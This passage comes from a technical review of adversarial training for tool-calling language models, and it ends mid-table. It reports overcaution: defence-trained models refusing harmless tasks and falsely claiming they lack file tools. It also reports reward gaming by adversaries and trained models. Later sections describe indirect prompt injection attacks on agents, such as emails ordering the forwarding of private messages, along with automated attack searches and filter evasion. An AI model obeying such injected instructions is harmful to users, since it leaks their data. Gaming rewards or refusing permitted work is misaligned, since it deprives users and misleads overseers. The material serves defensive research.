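| 7 | −0.75 | 0.13 | 0.58 |
| 8 | −1.00 | 0 | 0.11 |

The rule in the third column excludes impossible tasks but gives nearly impossible ones the highest reward. Tool-R0 treats all tasks solved in two to six of eight attempts as equally good, partly because eight attempts give only a rough estimate of difficulty.

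Tasks of medium difficulty are the most useful because a model learns very little from a task on which all its attempts earn the same reward. Tool-R0 trains on groups of four attempts. If each attempt either passes or fails, and passes with probability p, a group contains both passes and failures with probability 1 − p⁴ − (1 − p)⁴. That is 88% when p is a half, 68% when p is a quarter and 41% when p is an eighth. Tool-R0 also gives its tool-calling model partial credit, such as for choosing the right tool, so the model can still learn something from a group of four failures.

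The evidence for a reward of this shape is mixed. *GenEnv* (2025) uses a similar one, which favours tasks whose success rate is close to a chosen target. But *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) tested a reward that peaks at a success rate of a half and falls steadily to zero on both sides, and final validation accuracy dropped by 2%. That experiment used reasoning problems rather than tool calls, and its reward had a sharp peak, whereas Tool-R0's has a plateau.

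Giving no reward for zero successes also has a drawback, because it discards some of the hardest useful tasks. If the model gets a valid request right 10% of the time, all eight attempts will fail 43% of the time. The tradeoff seems worthwhile, because the same rule removes any task whose reference answer is so wrong that the model never produces it.

Ambiguity is a bigger problem, because a difficulty band cannot distinguish a hard request from one where the model has to guess. For example, if the model guesses four people in half of its eight attempts at the booking request with no party size, it matches the reference four times, and the adversary receives the full difficulty reward.

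Tool-R0 has some protection against this. Its adversary earns 0.4 if the correct tool is among the available tools, 0.4 if the call has all its required parameters, and 0.2 if every argument value other than booleans and nulls appears word for word in the request. It also earns up to 1 for how well the call fits the request, as rated by the tool-calling model. If the request omits the party size, the adversary loses the 0.2, but it can gain as much as 1 by moving a task into the difficulty band.

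The word-for-word check also discourages some good tasks. In the coin question from the first section, the user wrote "60%" and "five", while the correct call contains 0.6 and 5. That request would lose the 0.2, even though turning percentages into probabilities is the kind of step that models get wrong. The rule therefore gives the adversary a reason to write requests from which the model can copy every value.

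### What Tool-R0 gained, and from what

Training runs for three rounds. In each, the adversary trains for 50 steps and then writes 10,000 tasks to specification. Each task belongs to one of 32 domains, has two to eight available tools and requires one or two correct calls. A program removes near-duplicates. The tool-calling model then answers each remaining task several times, and a task is kept only if the answers agree well enough with the reference. From these, Acikgoz and colleagues choose 2,000 tasks of mixed difficulty, sort them from easy to hard and train the tool-calling model on them for another 50 steps. The agreement check partly works against the difficulty reward, because hard tasks are the ones on which the model's answers disagree.

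Acikgoz and colleagues tested the result on five public benchmarks of tool calling. The table shows accuracy in percent for two sizes of Qwen2.5.

| Benchmark | 1.5B before | 1.5B after | 3B before | 3B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolAlpaca | 35.96 | 47.36 | 45.61 | 53.51 |
| Seal-Tools | 47.27 | 83.00 | 69.72 | 78.23 |
| NexusRaven | 17.61 | 34.59 | 44.33 | 47.80 |
| API-Bank | 19.13 | 50.62 | 44.95 | 47.94 |
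| SNIPS | 4.29 | 20.86 | 14.28 | 15.57 |
| Average as published | 24.85 | 47.84 | 43.97 | 48.50 |

The 1.5B model nearly doubled its average score, while the 3B model gained only 4.53 points and a 3B Llama model gained 4.35. After training, the 1.5B model performed about as well as the trained 3B one, so much of what it learned was probably basic skills that the larger model already had.

The published averages are slightly off. The five scores of the trained 1.5B model average 47.29, not 47.84. The best of the four curated datasets took the same model to 46.06, so Tool-R0's lead over training on curated data shrinks to about 1.2 points. That lead depends heavily on Seal-Tools. On API-Bank, the model trained on curated data was ahead by more than 11 points.

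Tool-R0 has stronger grounds for claiming transfer across APIs than Guo and colleagues' method, in which the tools never change. Its adversary invents tools for every task, so the tool-calling model has to practise reading unfamiliar descriptions, and no benchmark item enters the training. But when Acikgoz and colleagues compared the text of several training sets with that of the benchmarks, Tool-R0's tasks were the most similar on average. They take this as a sign of broad coverage, but it also means that the benchmarks were less new to this model than to the models trained on curated data. They also chose the menu sizes to mimic evaluation benchmarks.

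The breakdown of errors fits the worry about copied values. Training nearly halved structural errors, such as choosing the wrong tool or adding arguments that don't exist. Wrong values and missing arguments also became less common but remained the largest group.

The most useful results for anyone planning such a run come from versions of Tool-R0 with a part removed or changed.

| Version, 1.5B model | Average accuracy | Gain over the untrained model |
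|---|---|---|
| Full Tool-R0 | 47.84 | 22.99 |
| Band with hard edges (reward 1 inside, 0 outside) | 44.10 | 19.25 |
| No difficulty reward | 43.54 | 18.69 |
| Adversary never trained | 41.65 | 16.80 |
| One set of weights for both models | 30.42 | 5.57 |

The model still reached 41.65 with an adversary that was never trained and only followed its prompt. So 16.8 of the 23 points gained came from practice on varied, filtered tasks, without an adversary that adapts.

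Training the adversary without the difficulty reward added another 1.9 points, and the difficulty reward, a band with smooth edges, added 4.3 more. A band with hard edges added only 0.6, even though the two versions differ only for tasks with one, seven or eight correct attempts. A plausible explanation is that if the tool-calling model solves nearly everything the adversary writes at first, the hard-edged band gives no difficulty reward, while the smooth one gives more for seven correct attempts than for eight. But the difference could also be chance. Acikgoz and colleagues say that preliminary repeats varied little, but they don't report standard errors.

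### Why the gains stop

When Acikgoz and colleagues extended training to five rounds, the smaller models peaked at about the third round and then levelled off or got slightly worse, while the 3B model kept improving slowly. The researchers suggest that the two small models reach a balance at the limit of the base model's knowledge.

The reward could contribute to this. By the second round, the adversary was earning about 98% of the possible total, so it had little left to gain by changing. A difficulty band gives full reward for any task that the model solves about half the time, even if the adversary has already written thousands of similar flight-booking tasks. Nothing in the reward pushes the adversary towards weaknesses it hasn't found yet. Acikgoz and colleagues themselves note that difficulty may be an imperfect guide to what a model can learn from a task. *CompassPlay* drops difficulty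 and rewards the task writer for the direction in which its tasks move the model being trained.

*Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) argues that the task writer and the checker must improve along with the model they train, and recommends passing the model's improvements back to them. Sharing one set of weights does this automatically, but it was by far the worst option in Tool-R0, perhaps because the adversary and the tool-calling model need conflicting weight updates. A less drastic option would be to start each round's adversary from the latest tool-calling model and then train the two separately.

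### Writing tasks from diagnosed failures

A success rate of 50% does not show why the other half of the attempts failed. SENTINEL, the loop from the first section, bases new tasks on the errors themselves. After every 192 practice tasks (12 batches of 16), it compares the latest errors with those of earlier rounds and adds at most ten new tasks about the ones that persist.

Wang and colleagues avoid impossible tasks by running the correct sequence of calls in the simulated shop before the customer's request is written. Their published prompt tells the task writer to reuse the correct calls from a task the model failed and rewrite only the customer's side. If the model confuses similar products, the task writer might add a second jacket that differs only in size. The calls are known to work, but the new request may not contain enough information to determine them. To prevent this, SENTINEL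 relies largely on an instruction to be specific enough.

They compared this with reinforcement learning on a fixed set of general retail tasks, starting from two versions of the same 4B model. The scores are the percentage of Tau2-Bench Retail tasks solved on the first attempt.

| Starting model | Before reinforcement learning | General tasks | Failure-driven tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 66.4 | 69.0 | 74.9 |
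| Fine-tuned on 2,872 retail examples | 74.3 | 68.1 | 78.1 |

Training on failure-driven tasks produced higher scores than training on general tasks, by 5.9 points when starting from the base model and 10.0 when starting from the fine-tuned model. Most of the second gap arose because the general tasks lowered the fine-tuned model's score by 6.2 points. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model began repeating the same call or learned to exploit flaws in the reward. Ordinary fine-tuning alone, which uses fewer resources, reached 74.3, almost as high as failure-driven training from the base model.

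With 114 test tasks, a single pass has a standard error of about 4 points. Repeated trials reduce that error somewhat, but the last gain, from 74.3 to 78.1, could still be luck. The overall advantage is more believable because the results from the two starting points agree.

The gains carried over only to new customers, orders and products, since the training and test environments share tool schemas and company policies. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that the loop can only target errors that show up during training, so it may never generate tasks for rare situations.

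HardGen identifies failures once, before training, and covers many more tools. In *From Failure to Mastery*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) wrote a difficult request for each of 2,095 tools and tested two small models on each request. Both models failed on 1,204 of the tools, which became the targets. A graph records which tools need the output of others, and a program uses it to build sequences of calls that lead to a target and run correctly.

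The next step makes the task hard by leaving the intermediate steps out of the request, but keeps it unambiguous by including all the information needed. For example, one sequence of tool calls looks up the postal codes of two cities and buys tickets between those codes. A model summarises this sequence as an imaginary tool that buys tickets between two named cities. Another model sees only the imaginary tool and writes a request for tickets from Rivermist to Stonebrook. The model in training has only the real tools, so it has to work out that it needs the postal codes.

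To check each task, a solver gets the description of the imaginary tool as a hint and up to three tries at each call, with feedback on its mistakes. Hao and colleagues keep the task only if every call ends up correct. The result was 27,000 training examples. They report these scores:

- On BFCL version 3, reinforcement learning on the examples raised Qwen3-4B from 62.13% to 79.14% overall, and from 22.13% to 63.13% on multi-turn conversations.
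- Without the hard requests, the same model reached 54.38% on multi-turn conversations.
- On the web search and memory tasks of BFCL version 4, which they kept as a held-out test, Llama-3.1-8B rose from 6.88% to 20.42%. The best of four other tool-calling models built on the same base scored 13.50%.

The hard requests account for 8.75 of the 41 points gained on conversations. This is similar to the result in Tool-R0, where an untrained adversary produced nearly three quarters of the gain. In both systems, most of the gain comes from good, checkable practice, and aiming that practice at weaknesses adds a smaller but useful amount.

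The version 4 result is the better evidence of transfer, because web search and memory tasks differ in kind from most of those in BFCL version 3. However, the model started from a very low score. On web search it went from 3% to 16%, about 26 more questions out of 200, and some of that gain may come from learning to carry on through several calls. Hao and colleagues also didn't repeat the version 4 test without the hard requests, so the gain can't be attributed to those requests. They say it remains to be explored how far HardGen generalises to entirely new API ecosystems or specialised domains. The method also needs tools that it can run, which rules out many proprietary APIs.

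### Regret: comparing with a stronger model

The hinted solver in HardGen tests whether a better model could have done a task, which a difficulty band does not. Regret builds this test into the reward. It is a better model's score on a task minus the score of the model in training. It is zero for an impossible task, because both models fail, and for a trivial one, because both succeed.

Dennis and colleagues used regret as the reward in PAIRED, a method that trains three models together. An adversary designs the task, a "protagonist" is the model they want to train, and an "antagonist" attempts the same task. The adversary and the antagonist are trained to increase the regret, which is the antagonist's score minus the protagonist's, and the protagonist is trained to reduce it. The adversary therefore gains from tasks that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't. If quicker solutions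 also score higher, the adversary's best choice is the easiest such task, so the difficulty rises gradually as the protagonist improves.

A policy that minimises worst-case regret will provably succeed on every solvable task, provided that a single policy can solve them all and that successes always score well above failures. The proof assumes that training finds the policy with the lowest worst-case regret, which can't be guaranteed.

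Their experiments tested transfer by training agents in a small grid where the adversary placed the walls, then testing them on layouts that a person had designed. In Labyrinth, agents trained with regret reached the goal in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for agents trained with a zero-sum adversary and none for agents trained on random layouts (domain randomisation). In Maze, the figures were 18%, 0% and 0%. Each method had only 50 trials per layout, but the differences are large. Regret had this advantage on layouts that were structurally new. On simple layouts that just had more or fewer walls than usual, all three methods transferred well, although the zero-sum adversary did worse on one of them.

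Regret is useful for tool calls because it can identify tasks that models can solve only by guessing. The success rates in the table are invented. Each model gets eight attempts, and regret is the difference between the two models' averages.

| Request | Model in training | Stronger model | Tool-R0's difficulty reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party size missing, both models guess | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 1.00 | 0 |
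| Hard but answerable | 1 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Very hard but answerable | 0 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Impossible | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Too easy | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0.11 | 0 |

PAIRED's method of estimating regret would reward requests that nobody can answer properly. To reduce noise, Dennis and colleagues subtracted the protagonist's average score from the antagonist's best score. Suppose both models guess the missing party size correctly a quarter of the time. The probability that at least one of the stronger model's eight guesses is right is 1 − 0.75⁸, or 90%, so the estimated regret averages about 0.65. Comparing the two models' average scores avoids this problem.

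An adversary can also game regret. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a PAIRED experiment in which the adversary seemed to tell the two agents apart. It pushed harder on the protagonist and made the task easier for the antagonist, which widened the gap between them without making a better task. This is harder to do with a written request because both models read the same text, but the adversary could still learn a style that happens to suit the stronger model.

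Work on language models has mostly used regret without the second model. *Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts* (2024) scores several responses to each prompt, uses the scores to estimate how informative the prompt is, and writes variations on the most informative prompts to approximate maximising regret. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, treats regret as serving the same purpose for environments as a learnability signal does for tasks. This comparison holds for impossible and trivial tasks, but the table shows that a measure based on one model's success rate can be misleading when the answer can be guessed.

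Tool-R0, SENTINEL and HardGen don't use regret, so its value for tool calling is untested. A fairly simple trial would have a larger model attempt each request with the same tool menu and number of tries as the trained model, and reward the adversary for the difference between their scores. A developer with a larger model could instead train the smaller one directly on its answers, but regret would still help to decide which requests are worth running the larger model on. Regret stops working as a reward once the trained model catches up with the larger one.

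### Signs of a badly chosen reward

Most of these problems appear in the adversary's output well before they affect a benchmark score. It helps to log the success rate of every task and to have a person read about fifty of the highest-reward tasks each round.

| Sign | Likely cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| More and more tasks defeat every attempt, and readers can't solve them either | The reward is highest when nothing succeeds | Give nothing when no attempt succeeds, or require a successful run by a stronger or hinted model |
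| In many "failures", the model asked a sensible question or chose an equally good value | Ambiguous requests or wrong reference answers | Compare average success with a stronger model's, and check that the request determines every value |
| Every argument can be copied straight from the request | A word-for-word check on values | Accept values that follow from the request by conversion or lookup |
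| Nearly all tasks succeed on every attempt, and the adversary's reward stays flat | A band with hard edges, or an adversary that is too weak | Smooth the edges, or use a larger adversary |
| The adversary's reward is close to its maximum, but held-out scores have stopped rising | Difficulty on target, with the same few errors behind it | Write tasks from diagnosed failures, change the mix of domains, or restart the adversary from the latest tool-calling model |
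| The model starts repeating calls or refusing requests it used to serve | The tool-calling model is exploiting its own reward | Penalise repeated calls, and add ordinary answerable tasks |
| An adversary that never trained does just as well | The gain comes from practice and filtering | Keep the filters and stop training the adversary |

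## Training agents against malicious instructions in tool results

The adversaries so far write tasks or the wording of tasks, but an adversary can also write what a tool returns. For example, a user might ask a model to summarise the latest email, which contains an instruction to forward the user's private messages to a stranger. The model reads the email in the same prompt as the user's request, and it may obey both. Security researchers call this attack an indirect prompt injection. In a direct injection, the attacker types the instruction into the conversation as the user.

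OpenAI has run this kind of adversarial training on a far larger scale than anyone has reported for hard requests. Some of the results are evidence about transfer, but mostly about transfer to new attacks. They provide much less evidence about models calling the wrong tool or passing the wrong arguments.

### What the attacker controls

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the threat model that Google DeepMind uses. The attacker can't change the user's request and doesn't know the user's private data, but can plant text in something the model will retrieve. An attack succeeds if the model calls a particular function, such as one that sends email, with the private data as an argument and the attacker as the recipient. It doesn't succeed if the model only prints the call as text.

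An injection in a tool result doesn't change the user's request, so the correct calls are the ones the model should have made without it. If the user wants a table for four, the model should book for four whatever the restaurant's web page contains. A hard but sincere request can change the correct call because it changes what the user asks for, which is what caused the incorrect labels in Guo and colleagues' method.

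The attacker can still cheat in other ways, such as by deleting information the task needs or altering something no real attacker could reach. In *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI therefore lets its automated attacker change only one tool response or a few unprivileged files. Programs and judge models reject attacks that break the rules.

The two kinds of training also reward nearly opposite habits. Both require the model to read a text closely, but it has to follow the text's instructions to serve a hard request and ignore them to resist an injection. An attack success rate means little without a task completion rate, because a model that refuses every task never obeys an attacker.

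### Training against every earlier attacker

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety*, trained an attacker and a tool-calling model together, in a method they call ARLAS. (This is a different group from the one behind SENTINEL.) The tool-calling model, or agent, does small tasks on simulated web pages and has some invented private details in its prompt, such as a password. At every step, the attacker reads the page and writes an injection, which a program inserts at a random line. The agent then chooses its next action. An episode lasts at most five steps and ends in one of three ways:

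| Outcome | Attacker's reward | Agent's reward |
|---|---|---|
| The agent puts private details into a tool call | +1 | −1 |
| The agent completes the task | −1 | +1 |
| The agent fails the task or runs out of steps | −1 | −1 |

Wang and colleagues call the game zero-sum, but as in Guo and colleagues' version, both sides lose in one case. The exception is useful here because the agent gains nothing by refusing to act, and the attacker gains nothing by just making the page confusing.

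Without training, the attacker would rarely succeed and the agent would rarely finish a task, so the two models first imitate successful episodes, filtered from 10,000 that larger models played. Both then train with reinforcement learning on 128 tasks, with 16 episodes of each task per iteration. Wang and colleagues found that some tasks were impossible because the page description lacked necessary information, so they kept only tasks that a larger model solved more than 20% of the time.

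In each episode, the agent trains against a version of the attacker picked at random from all the saved ones, so that the agent doesn't forget how to resist old attacks while it learns to resist new ones. By the fifteenth iteration, it meets the newest attacker in only about one episode in fifteen. The attacker always trains against the newest agent, since attacks that work only on older agents are of no use.

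Agents from later in training leaked less and completed more tasks against any given attacker, while later attackers succeeded more often against any given agent. When Wang and colleagues paired agents and attackers from the same stage of training, attacks succeeded more often at later stages. The attacker was therefore finding new weaknesses faster than the agent could remove them, and a new attacker trained against the finished agent would probably find more.

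### Which ARLAS tests were new to the agent

The training tasks came from BrowserGym, a collection of web tasks. Wang and colleagues ran their main test on other BrowserGym tasks, where the kind of page, the available actions and the private details at stake were familiar from training. They tested the final agent from each training method against the final attacker from every method. The ARLAS agent leaked the least against every attacker, including those trained by other methods.

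The second test used *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with injections planted in the tool results. Wang and colleagues present AgentDojo as unseen and mention only BrowserGym when describing their training data, although *AdvSim2Real* (2026), a later study of web agents, describes ARLAS as training in both environments. AgentDojo is thus the only new environment in the study, with new tools, domains and attack patterns. The table gives the results for Gemma3 12B, averaged over three training runs.

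| Training | Attack success, % | Tasks completed, % |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 6.3 | 24.4 |
| Tasks only, no attacker | 8.0 | 21.4 |
| Attacker and critic with frozen weights | 6.5 | 25.7 |
| Learning attacker, newest version only | 6.6 | 23.5 |
| SPAG, an earlier self-play method | 5.4 | 26.2 |
| ARLAS | 5.4 | 25.8 |

Compared with the base model, ARLAS reduced attack success by 0.9 percentage points and raised completion by 1.4 points. On Qwen3 14B, attack success had little room to improve, falling from 1.6% to 1.4%. These gains are small, especially compared with the clear advantage on BrowserGym.

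An agent that practised web tasks without an attacker became more vulnerable on AgentDojo and completed fewer tasks than the base model. Compared with that agent, the ARLAS agent had an attack success rate 2.6 points lower and a task completion rate 4.4 points higher. Most of this gain came from practising with injected text of some kind and, as in Tool-R0, didn't depend on training the attacker. An agent trained against an attacker with frozen weights completed almost exactly as many tasks as the ARLAS agent, and attacks on it succeeded only 1.1 points more often.

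Wang and colleagues conclude that training against the whole history of attackers is critical for generalisation. The result for training against only the newest attacker supports this, but the result for SPAG doesn't. SPAG, which they cite among the methods that pair the latest agent with the latest attacker, did as well as ARLAS on AgentDojo.

They also show that the attacks became more varied, as measured by the average distance between their embeddings. This average includes attacks from all stages of training, so it would rise even if each attacker used only one kind of attack, as long as successive attackers used different kinds. That may still be enough variety for an agent that trains against all of them.

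### Fixed and adaptive attacks

A fixed test uses attacks written before the defence existed. In an adaptive test, the attacker knows about the defence, or can at least try attacks on it and revise them. Training on known attacks can teach a model to recognise only those attacks, and a fixed test of similar attacks won't reveal this.

*AgentDojo* tests a defence that repeats the user's instructions after every tool call. This worked reasonably well against the benchmark's own attack, but *AgentDojo* warns that it would probably fail if an attacker also told the model to ignore later instructions.

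*AutoDojo* (2026) compares a fixed attack with newly generated ones on AgentDojo's tasks. When a filter called PIGuard screened the tool results, the fixed attack never succeeded against DeepSeek-v4-Pro, but the generated attacks succeeded 8.2% of the time. That was more often than the fixed attack succeeded with no filter at all. Testing only the fixed attack would have missed this remaining vulnerability.

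The attackers in the ARLAS tests on BrowserGym wrote a new injection for each page, but their weights were frozen, and Wang and colleagues did not train a new attacker against the finished agent. The AgentDojo tests apparently used the benchmark's own attacks. The 5.4% is best read as a result on unfamiliar attacks, not on attacks trained to defeat the finished agent.

Wallace and colleagues gave an attacker model with no special training a fixed number of queries to a target. The attacker broke more of the test cases when it could see the result of each attempt before making the next than when it made the same number of independent attempts, and this advantage grew with the number of queries.

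### Gemini and GPT-Red

Google uses search procedures to find injections. One has a language model suggest an injection, measures how close the target came to obeying it, and has a second model suggest improvements. Another adds random text and keeps whatever raises the chance of success. A third explores a tree of variations using only the target's replies. Since the attacker doesn't know the private data, an injection has to work across many conversations. Shi and colleagues score each injection on 500 conversations not used in the search.

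In every reported scenario, at least one of the three attack procedures found an injection that worked against an undefended version of Gemini 2.0 in over 70% of the test conversations. The tests did not include the further safeguards in the public product.

To train Gemini 2.5, Google mainly used a fourth procedure, which rewrites successful injections into thousands of new styles and situations. The attacker's weights don't change, so this is adversarial training that uses a search instead of a trained adversary. Shi and colleagues then ran the stricter kind of test, using attacks adapted to the new model. They write that adversarial training made the model harder to attack without noticeably harming its other abilities, but that it is clearly insufficient as the only defence. They also found that models better at following instructions were sometimes easier to attack. This gives some reason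 to doubt that one kind of robustness brings the other, since handling a sincere request well mostly means following instructions.

GPT-Red trains the attacker's weights, using computation that Wallace and colleagues compare with that of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning runs. In each episode, the attacker gets a goal, such as making the agent send a secret key to an outside address, and a place to insert text. It can test attacks on the agent and revise them before submitting one. A program then inserts the attack and lets the agent continue. An invalid attack earns the attacker a reward of 0. The agent earns its reward by resisting the attack and completing the original task. In ARLAS the agent faces many attackers, while in GPT-Red the attacker also faces many agents, so that it learns to probe each model for weaknesses instead of specialising in one.

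Wallace and colleagues report that their attacker, GPT-Red, transfers broadly to unseen goals, environments and target models. In scenarios from a 2025 public competition, with goals and environments unlike those in its training, it found more working attacks than human experts did. An attacker that generalises should be more useful for training and testing agents, but this doesn't show that agents trained against it generalise as well.

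The best-known figure for agents comes from OpenAI, which reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had one-sixth as many failures as an earlier model on the company's hardest benchmark of direct injections. OpenAI credits this robustness to its use of GPT-Red in training. The Hacker News (2026) identifies the earlier model as GPT-5.5, from four months before. However, direct injections come from the user, not from a tool result, and the two models surely differ in more than this training. Wallace and colleagues also report that self-play made agents more robust on held-out tests, but this result is again averaged over direct injections.

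Training against weaker attackers did not protect OpenAI's models from a stronger one. OpenAI had used weaker predecessors of GPT-Red in training every production model since GPT-5.2, yet GPT-Red's attacks reliably succeeded against all the models up to GPT-5.5. Something similar happened with Atlas, OpenAI's web browser with a built-in agent. OpenAI shipped a newly trained model for it after internal automated testing uncovered a new class of injections. Repeated training of this kind probably helps by making each attack harder to find, but a model's record against past attackers is a poor guide to how it will perform against new ones.

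### What defence training can cost

A model that has learned to distrust text may distrust harmless text as well. In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (2026) report that a defence called SecAlign increased the share of tasks on which Mistral-7B ran out of steps from 49.5% to 99%, and the share for Llama-3-8B from 13% to 36.1%. The paper also compares 99% for defence-trained models with 13% for undefended ones, but those two figures come from different models.

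Li and Zhao used the 97 AgentDojo tasks without real attacks, set a limit of ten steps, and added attack-like phrases to about 30% of the tool results. StruQ, the other defence in the table, marks instructions and data with separate tags. All figures in the table are percentages of tasks.

| Model | Defence training | Valid first action | Ran out of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 96.9 | 13.4 |
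| Llama-3-8B | StruQ | 22.7 | 19.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | SecAlign | 52.6 | 36.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Meta SecAlign | 94.8 | 14.4 |
| Mistral-7B | None | 97.9 | 49.5 |
| Mistral-7B | StruQ | 23.7 | 85.6 |
| Mistral-7B | SecAlign | 53.6 | 99.0 |

The most convincing evidence of harm is in the column of first actions. At that point the prompt contains only the user's task and the list of tools, with no tool results that could hide a malicious instruction. The SecAlign models still refused to act on nearly half of the tasks, sometimes responding that they had no access to files when the prompt listed the file tools. The StruQ models mostly produced calls that the program couldn't parse. Li and Zhao checked that StruQ's tags were not the cause.

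How much this harmed the finished work is less certain. Li and Zhao define completion as finishing with the correct result, but their completion rates seem to count every task the model finished. In every row, the tasks completed and the tasks that ran out of steps add up to 100%, which would mean that no model ever finished with a wrong answer. That is hard to believe of models this small. Wang and colleagues' larger Gemma model completed only 24.4% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, and attacks succeeded too rarely to explain the difference from Llama's 86.6%. With StruQ, Llama finished 41.2% of the tasks within two steps, although its first action was valid on only 22.7%. At least 18% of the tasks must therefore have ended with a final answer and no successful tool call before it.

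Li and Zhao's claim that defence training also weakens security should be read with similar caution. On a set of 289 difficult attacks, the undefended Llama refused 82.7% and the SecAlign version refused 26.7%, but 160 of those attacks were chosen because an undefended model had refused them and a defended one had not. Li and Zhao say they designed the set to show what kinds of failure occur, not how often, and the comparison should be used only for that.

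Even so, the damage to first actions is too large to dismiss, and the training data may explain it. StruQ and SecAlign train on fixed collections of examples, without an adversary that learns. In the SecAlign example that Li and Zhao print, the user asks for the contents of a file that contains an injection. The preferred answer points out the suspicious text but doesn't list the contents. A model trained on thousands of such examples could easily learn that declining is the safe choice. ARLAS and GPT-Red, by contrast, reward the agent for finishing the user's task, and in ARLAS the agent loses as much reward for refusing as for leaking.

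Even training on fixed data doesn't always make an agent run out of steps much more often. Meta SecAlign, the version that Meta released, ran out of steps on 14.4% of tasks, one point more than the undefended Llama-3-8B. The comparison doesn't include its own base model, Llama-3.1-8B. When Li and Zhao labelled tool results as untrusted input, as Meta intended, Meta SecAlign completed 89.7% of tasks. With 97 tasks, each of these figures has a standard error of 3 to 4 points, so none of these Llama results can be distinguished from no change.

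Adding a filter can also make an agent worse at ordinary tasks, and could do so more than training the model does. In *AutoDojo*'s test, the PIGuard filter cut DeepSeek-v4-Pro's success on tasks without attacks from 89.5% to 54.4%.

Including harmless examples gives an agent a reason to distinguish harmless tool results from injected ones instead of treating them all as hostile. *CoER* (2026), another method that trains attacker and agent together, uses 12,705 training examples, a quarter of which contain no attack and train only the agent. *CoDeL* (2026), a related method, puts demonstrations of both harmless and injected tool results in the agent's prompt.

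### Bearing on ordinary tool-use errors

The most direct evidence of how learning to resist injections affects ordinary work comes from the ARLAS tests without an attack, where the ARLAS agent did about as well on BrowserGym as the agent that had only practised tasks. Learning to resist injections therefore had little further effect beyond that of the practice itself. Wang and colleagues' higher completion rates on AgentDojo are consistent with this, because they measured them under attack, where an agent can complete more tasks simply by not being diverted. None of these studies breaks down the remaining failures into wrong tools, wrong arguments and missing steps, so a model could have become better at one and worse at another.

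*AutoDojo* groups the banking tasks by how much the user leaves for the agent to decide. Attacks on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 66.7% of the time on the most open-ended tasks and 13.9% of the time on fully specified ones. The groups are small, but the pattern makes sense. If the user writes "pay whatever is due", the agent has to take its instructions from the bill and has little to check them against. A model that asked the user about whatever a request left undecided would probably be harder to divert and also better at ordinary tasks, because it would stop guessing details such as party sizes.

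In other cases the two aims conflict. An API may return an error message with instructions to resend the date in another format, and the agent should follow them. In τ³-Bench's banking tasks, the agent has to follow instructions in retrieved documents to unlock its tools. Training a model to ignore all instructions in tool results could make it fail these tasks, and a test of attack success would not show these failures.

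Anyone training on hard requests could borrow a technique from the attack studies. In *AdvSim2Real*, the attacker is rewarded only if the agent succeeds on a saved run without the injection and fails with it. An adversary that rewrites requests could similarly be rewarded only when the tool-calling model answers the seed request correctly and the rewrite incorrectly. This would stop the adversary from being rewarded for seeds that were already too hard or wrongly labelled, and it would let researchers attribute each rewarded failure to the new wording. The validity filter would still be necessary, because this rule wouldn't catch a rewrite that changes the right answer.

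## Why robustness to an adversary may or may not carry over

A short mathematical argument gives conditions under which adversarial training is certain to help on inputs the adversary never produced. No published tool-calling system meets them, so the practical question is how much goes wrong when each one fails. The clearest evidence comes from games, image recognition and question answering, and much of it predates tool-calling models.

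### The worst-case objective

Let x stand for everything the tool-calling model reads, including the request, the tool descriptions and whatever the tools return. Let A be the set of inputs the adversary can produce, and let L(θ, x) be the probability that a model with weights θ gets x wrong. Adversarial training aims for

minimum over θ of ( maximum over x in A of L(θ, x) )

The adversary searches for the input on which the model fails most often (the inner maximum), and training makes this worst failure as rare as possible (the outer minimum).

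Suppose the search is exact and training brings the worst failure rate down to 5%. The model then fails each input in A at most 5% of the time. If A contains every task in deployment, the average error in deployment is also at most 5%, whatever mix of tasks users bring. This holds even for tasks the adversary never wrote, because an exact search would have found any task it could write that the model failed more often.

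The bound is useless if the worst failure rate stays high. One impossible request in A puts the maximum at 100% for every possible model, so the objective can't tell a good model from a bad one. (The regret reward in PAIRED avoids this.)

Real systems also maximise something slightly different from the worst-case loss. Guo and colleagues' adversary, for example, maximises its average reward over all the requests it writes. With unlimited training and no bonus for variety, it could maximise this average by repeating the single worst request, and the two objectives would agree. Because they stop its training early, their tool-calling model trains on a spread of fairly hard requests, which is probably better for transfer but comes with no guarantee.

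### What the guarantee assumes

For robustness to carry over, the adversary must be able to generate the kinds of tasks the model will face in deployment. An adversary that is a language model can in principle write any text, but each method lets it change only part of the input. Guo and colleagues' adversary never changes a tool. ARLAS's adversary changes only the text of web pages. Tool-R0 invents tools but compares the model's calls with a reference answer, so the model gets no practice with tools that return errors.

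The search must also be exact, and searches by language models are far from exact. If one rewrite in 10,000 triggers a particular weakness, a run of 5,000 rewrites has only a 39% chance of containing at least one that does. Reinforcement learning can't help until one turns up, because the adversary has received no reward for requests of that kind.

L must measure real errors. If some reference answers are wrong, the bound covers only how well the calls agree with the references, not whether they are correct.

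If these three assumptions held, a model that had memorised a million separate corrections would satisfy the bound as well as one that had learned the causes of its errors. In practice the search covers a tiny part of an incomplete set, so robustness outside that part depends on a fourth assumption, that the model learns the cause of an error (such as not reading parameter descriptions) rather than a superficial feature of the request (such as a percent sign).

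### An adversary that reaches a third of the errors

In a hypothetical example, a model fails 30% of deployed tasks. Unclear requests account for 10 percentage points, unfamiliar tool schemas for 10, and errors that tools return, such as a rejected date, for the other 10. The adversary only rewrites requests. Training against it removes 80% of the failures from unclear requests and changes nothing else, so the model still fails 2 + 10 + 10 = 22% of tasks. The table compares this with two other possible outcomes.

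| Outcome | Unclear requests | Unfamiliar schemas | Runtime errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
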